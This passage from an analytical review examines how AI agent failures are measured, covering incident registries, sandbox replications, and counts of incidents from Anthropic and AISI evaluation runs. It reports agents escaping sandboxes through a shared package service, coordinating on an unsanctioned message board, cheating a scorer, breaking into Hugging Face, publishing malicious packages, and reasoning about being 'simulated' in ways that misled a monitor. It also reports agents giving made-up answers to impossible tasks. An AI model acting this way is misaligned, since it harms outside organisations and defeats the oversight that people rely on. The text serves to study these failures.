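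Lu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial gap between research and production, but their main results do not include the same agents' scores on matched research tasks. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the production setting. The score also measures performance on realistic tasks in isolated test environments, and nobody compared it with the same agents' results for the companies' customers.

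The study gives stronger evidence that the harness and the mix of contexts matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but 53.45 in Codex, while GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. In the product where it scored highest, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83 on procurement and 36 on human resources, so a company that used it only to screen applicants would learn little from the overall average.

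Small differences in the ranking are less certain than Lu and colleagues suggest. They ran the best combination three times and give a 95% interval of ±1.83 points, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual calculation for three runs gives about ±4.5 points. The 11-point difference between Claude Code and Codex is well outside that margin, but the differences of about 3 points between Claude Code and the next two products are within it.

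Some companies raised their standards during the study as agents improved. If standards also rose between a forecast and its check, the measured failure rate could increase without any change in the agent. Williams and colleagues fixed their graders in advance for this reason.

*AlphaEval* also includes tasks that cannot be completed, like some of the office agent's. When a procurement problem had no solution that met every constraint, most responses gave a made-up "best effort" answer instead of reporting that no solution existed.

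## What records of deployed agents and incidents show

Real use includes situations that nobody thought to test, so records of deployed agents can reveal failures that every sandbox missed. But most public records are catalogues of things that went wrong. The number of incidents in a catalogue is roughly

sessions × incident rate × share of incidents that become public and reach the catalogue.

The number of incidents in a catalogue is the product of the number of sessions, the incident rate per session and the share of incidents that are recorded. Working out the incident rate therefore requires a count of sessions and a rough estimate of how many incidents stay hidden.

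### Catalogues of incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. They separate realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Realised harm occurred in 184 records, or 38%, but this share depends mostly on how events became public:

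| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers had published twice as many vulnerability reports and demonstrations, but the same small number had caused harm, the overall share that caused harm would have fallen from 38% to 24% without any change in how agents behave.

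The same problem distorts comparisons between kinds of agent. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The similar shares after reweighting don't show that autonomy is harmless, because the registry doesn't record how often each kind of agent was used.

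The registry is more useful for finding gaps in coverage. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in a tool's response. In the registry, 92 records describe failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting files or publishing something without being told to. No reweighting of InjecAgent results could give a rate for those failures, and the comparison doesn't show how common they are either. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have affected what they collected and how they classified it.

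A second catalogue points to the same gap. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) started from 253 reports, confirmed 244 against other sources, and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent typically did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with a live website.

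The claim that harm in practice comes mostly from agents' own decisions is based on those 72 cases and holds only for them. Across all 199 cases, the most common cause was instructions from an untrusted source (82 cases), because researchers mostly demonstrate attacks. The catalogue also includes only cases where an agent's choice caused the harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often something else did.

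Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Assuming the share of incidents that became public stayed the same, incidents per unit of work would have fallen by about 30% if agents did ten times as much work per month, but more than tripled if they did only twice as much.

### Rebuilding incidents in a sandbox

Wang and colleagues also turned 96 of the incidents into 108 sandbox tests. All but two have a matched control that keeps the task but removes the hazard blamed for the harm. In the control for the shared database case, tests run on a temporary copy of the database. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it.

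The headline result, that 89% of the 108 replications reproduced the reported harm, includes successes from outside the main runs. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 replications. The other 39 successes came from older or weaker models, or from later versions of the replications.

These tests measure the violation rate in situations known to occur in real work, which a purely invented suite might leave out. The transport formula also requires the share of sessions in which those situations occur. The developer would have to estimate that share from ordinary logs, because sessions in which an agent noticed and avoided the hazard rarely produce an incident report.

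### Two counts with a denominator

Two organisations have published both the number of incidents they found and the number of runs they examined. Their figures come from cybersecurity evaluations that reached the live internet, so they reflect real consequences but not ordinary use.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July 2026. In each, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. One incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so the three incidents involved six runs in total.

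The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in the same month. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
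| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with an incident | 6 | 10 |
| Rate | 0.0043% | 8.2% |
| 95% interval | 0.0016% to 0.0093% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any action beyond the test's scope |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs with incidents | Open on purpose |
| Reason for the review | The Hugging Face intrusion | A security alert during this evaluation |

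AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's. The combined rate, 16 in 141,128 or 0.011%, describes neither set of runs. The outcomes differ because many of AISI's 19 actions were unsuccessful attempts, which Anthropic's definition would exclude. The runs also differ because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run that might have had it.

The tasks and instructions also differed. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it had to leave the intended scope to solve the task. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent had what it needed for the intended solution. AISI also examined this evaluation because something had gone wrong, which tends to make the rate higher than in similar evaluations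 where nobody had noticed a problem.

Rates also differed between models. Nine of AISI's 10 runs came from the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (interval 10% to 36%). The other came from the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from the 44 runs with the remaining five models.

Both sets of intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. If we count Anthropic's three incidents instead of its six runs, the rate is 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2.

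Anthropic has since raised its count to four incidents in seven runs, because its first search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is a rate about 2,900 times lower than the original one, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so could hardly have contained such an incident.

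The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is only weak evidence that it finds nearly all incidents. A search that detects half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

### When the boundary fails

A sandbox can have a clean record because the agent never tries to leave its scope, or because the boundary blocks every attempt. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two by writing the chance of an escape at each attempt as

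e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose an agent tries in 2% of its attempts. If the sandbox lets 1 in 100 succeed and deployment lets half succeed, the escape rates are 0.02% and 1%, although the agent's behaviour is the same. A developer should therefore record blocked attempts and combine their rate with the permissions of the real product. This works only approximately, because an agent may try more or less often after the environment blocks it.

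The escape rate also depends on how many attempts an agent is allowed. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing properly at each attempt, it escapes in about 9% of runs capped at 10 attempts and 43% of runs capped at 100. Bouke found that none of 102 agent-safety evaluations reported everything needed to calculate such figures. In 20 of 22 public incidents, the environment had allowed an effect outside the agent's scope.

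In the best-documented failure of a sandbox boundary, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access but shared an internal service that supplied software packages. They used this service to exchange messages and then to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

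An early warning sign came in May, when agents began leaving each other messages through the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, added new restrictions and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

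*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. They developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Three people worked on the inquiry at OpenAI for a total of only six days, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the inquiry's report.

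About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, but a developer could not apply this 58% misbehaviour rate to another setting. The agents shared messages, tools and credentials, so their decisions were far from independent. The evaluation included tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were only those that used the board. The agents also lacked the safeguards and system prompts of OpenAI's products, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

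Wang and colleagues tested one step of the incident in a controlled experiment. They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate tasks, and half of the agents could not finish because a decryption key had gone to someone else. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. A developer who copied the task but left out that line would have recorded no coordination.

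### How agents acted when a target seemed real

The experiments on test recognition raised the worry that agents behave well only when they suspect a test. The Claude incidents may show the opposite bias, because some models justified harmful actions by saying that their surroundings were simulated. If an agent misbehaves more when it believes it is in a simulation, sandbox tests will overstate how often it misbehaves in deployment, provided the agent recognises that its deployed work is real.

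The models in Anthropic's three July incidents reacted differently to signs that they had reached real systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this.
- An internal research model concluded that it was using a replica of the internet. When it realised that its target was real, it stopped.
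- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. It continued the attack.

Anthropic re-ran the models from chosen points in these transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it did so in only about 5.5% of re-runs from the same point. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

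The incidents were not controlled comparisons of real and simulated targets, since each involved a different model and task. Anthropic also studied only incidents that had ended in a break-in, so a model that noticed the open connection at once and left it alone would not appear among them. The re-runs vary the evidence more carefully, but they start from the same selected transcripts.

A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what it believed. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' written reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that it should not have based such strong claims on it. AISI likewise cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

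Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake, so the results don't show what the models would do if they believed everything was real. Anthropic also cautions that its automated tester tries to provoke misconduct, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

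### Counting violations in live use

Monitoring can supply the session counts that catalogues lack. Williams and colleagues' production rates use such a count as their denominator, but they cover single replies in consumer chat. Anthropic reports that it now monitors nearly all of its internal agent use offline, by reviewing transcripts afterwards.

The resulting rates will depend on what the monitor can detect. When Anthropic applied its offline monitor to the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's behaviour if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. A change in how a model writes could therefore raise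 or lower the measured violation rate even if its behaviour stayed the same.

Safeguards in the live product also affect the count, as with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, would have stopped all three July incidents early, so a count of completed harm in deployment would not have included them.

### Whether the served model is the tested one

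These comparisons assume that the agent in use is the one the evaluator tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether outsiders can check this, using public documentation from seven providers that develop models and six that host them. None of the 13 published enough to connect a safety evaluation to the system users reach. That would require a version number for the evaluated model, a matching identifier for the served one, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation.

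The paper also describes four small tests of live systems, including one that repeated the same queries over 30 days. Responses varied with the hosting service, the language and the date. Without public information linking the live system to a tested version, an outsider can't tell whether such variation comes from a different model, a new system prompt or a filter.

*Silent Updates* (2026) audited nine providers and found that seven reported quantitative safety metrics and six compared successive versions. But a model's public name may not identify a single version. According to Google's documentation, the automatically updated name of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable release, so a customer who logs only that name may unknowingly combine sessions from two models.

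This weakens any deployment estimate that an outsider bases on a published evaluation. A difference between the sandbox and deployment rates could come from a model update, and an equivalence test or a pooled estimate might use data from two different agents. Both audits cover only public information, so the developer may have internal records that solve the problem.

A developer can measure how much an update changes behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes the statistic

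D = share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes,

where the outcomes are categories such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If one category is "violation", the violation rate on those requests cannot have changed by more than D.

This limit is loose for rare violations because agents vary from run to run. If the office agent committed violations independently in 0.2% of runs, two runs of the same version would differ about 0.4% of the time. An update that changed nothing would then give D ≈ 0.4%, and the limit would allow a new violation rate of up to 0.6%, three times the old one.
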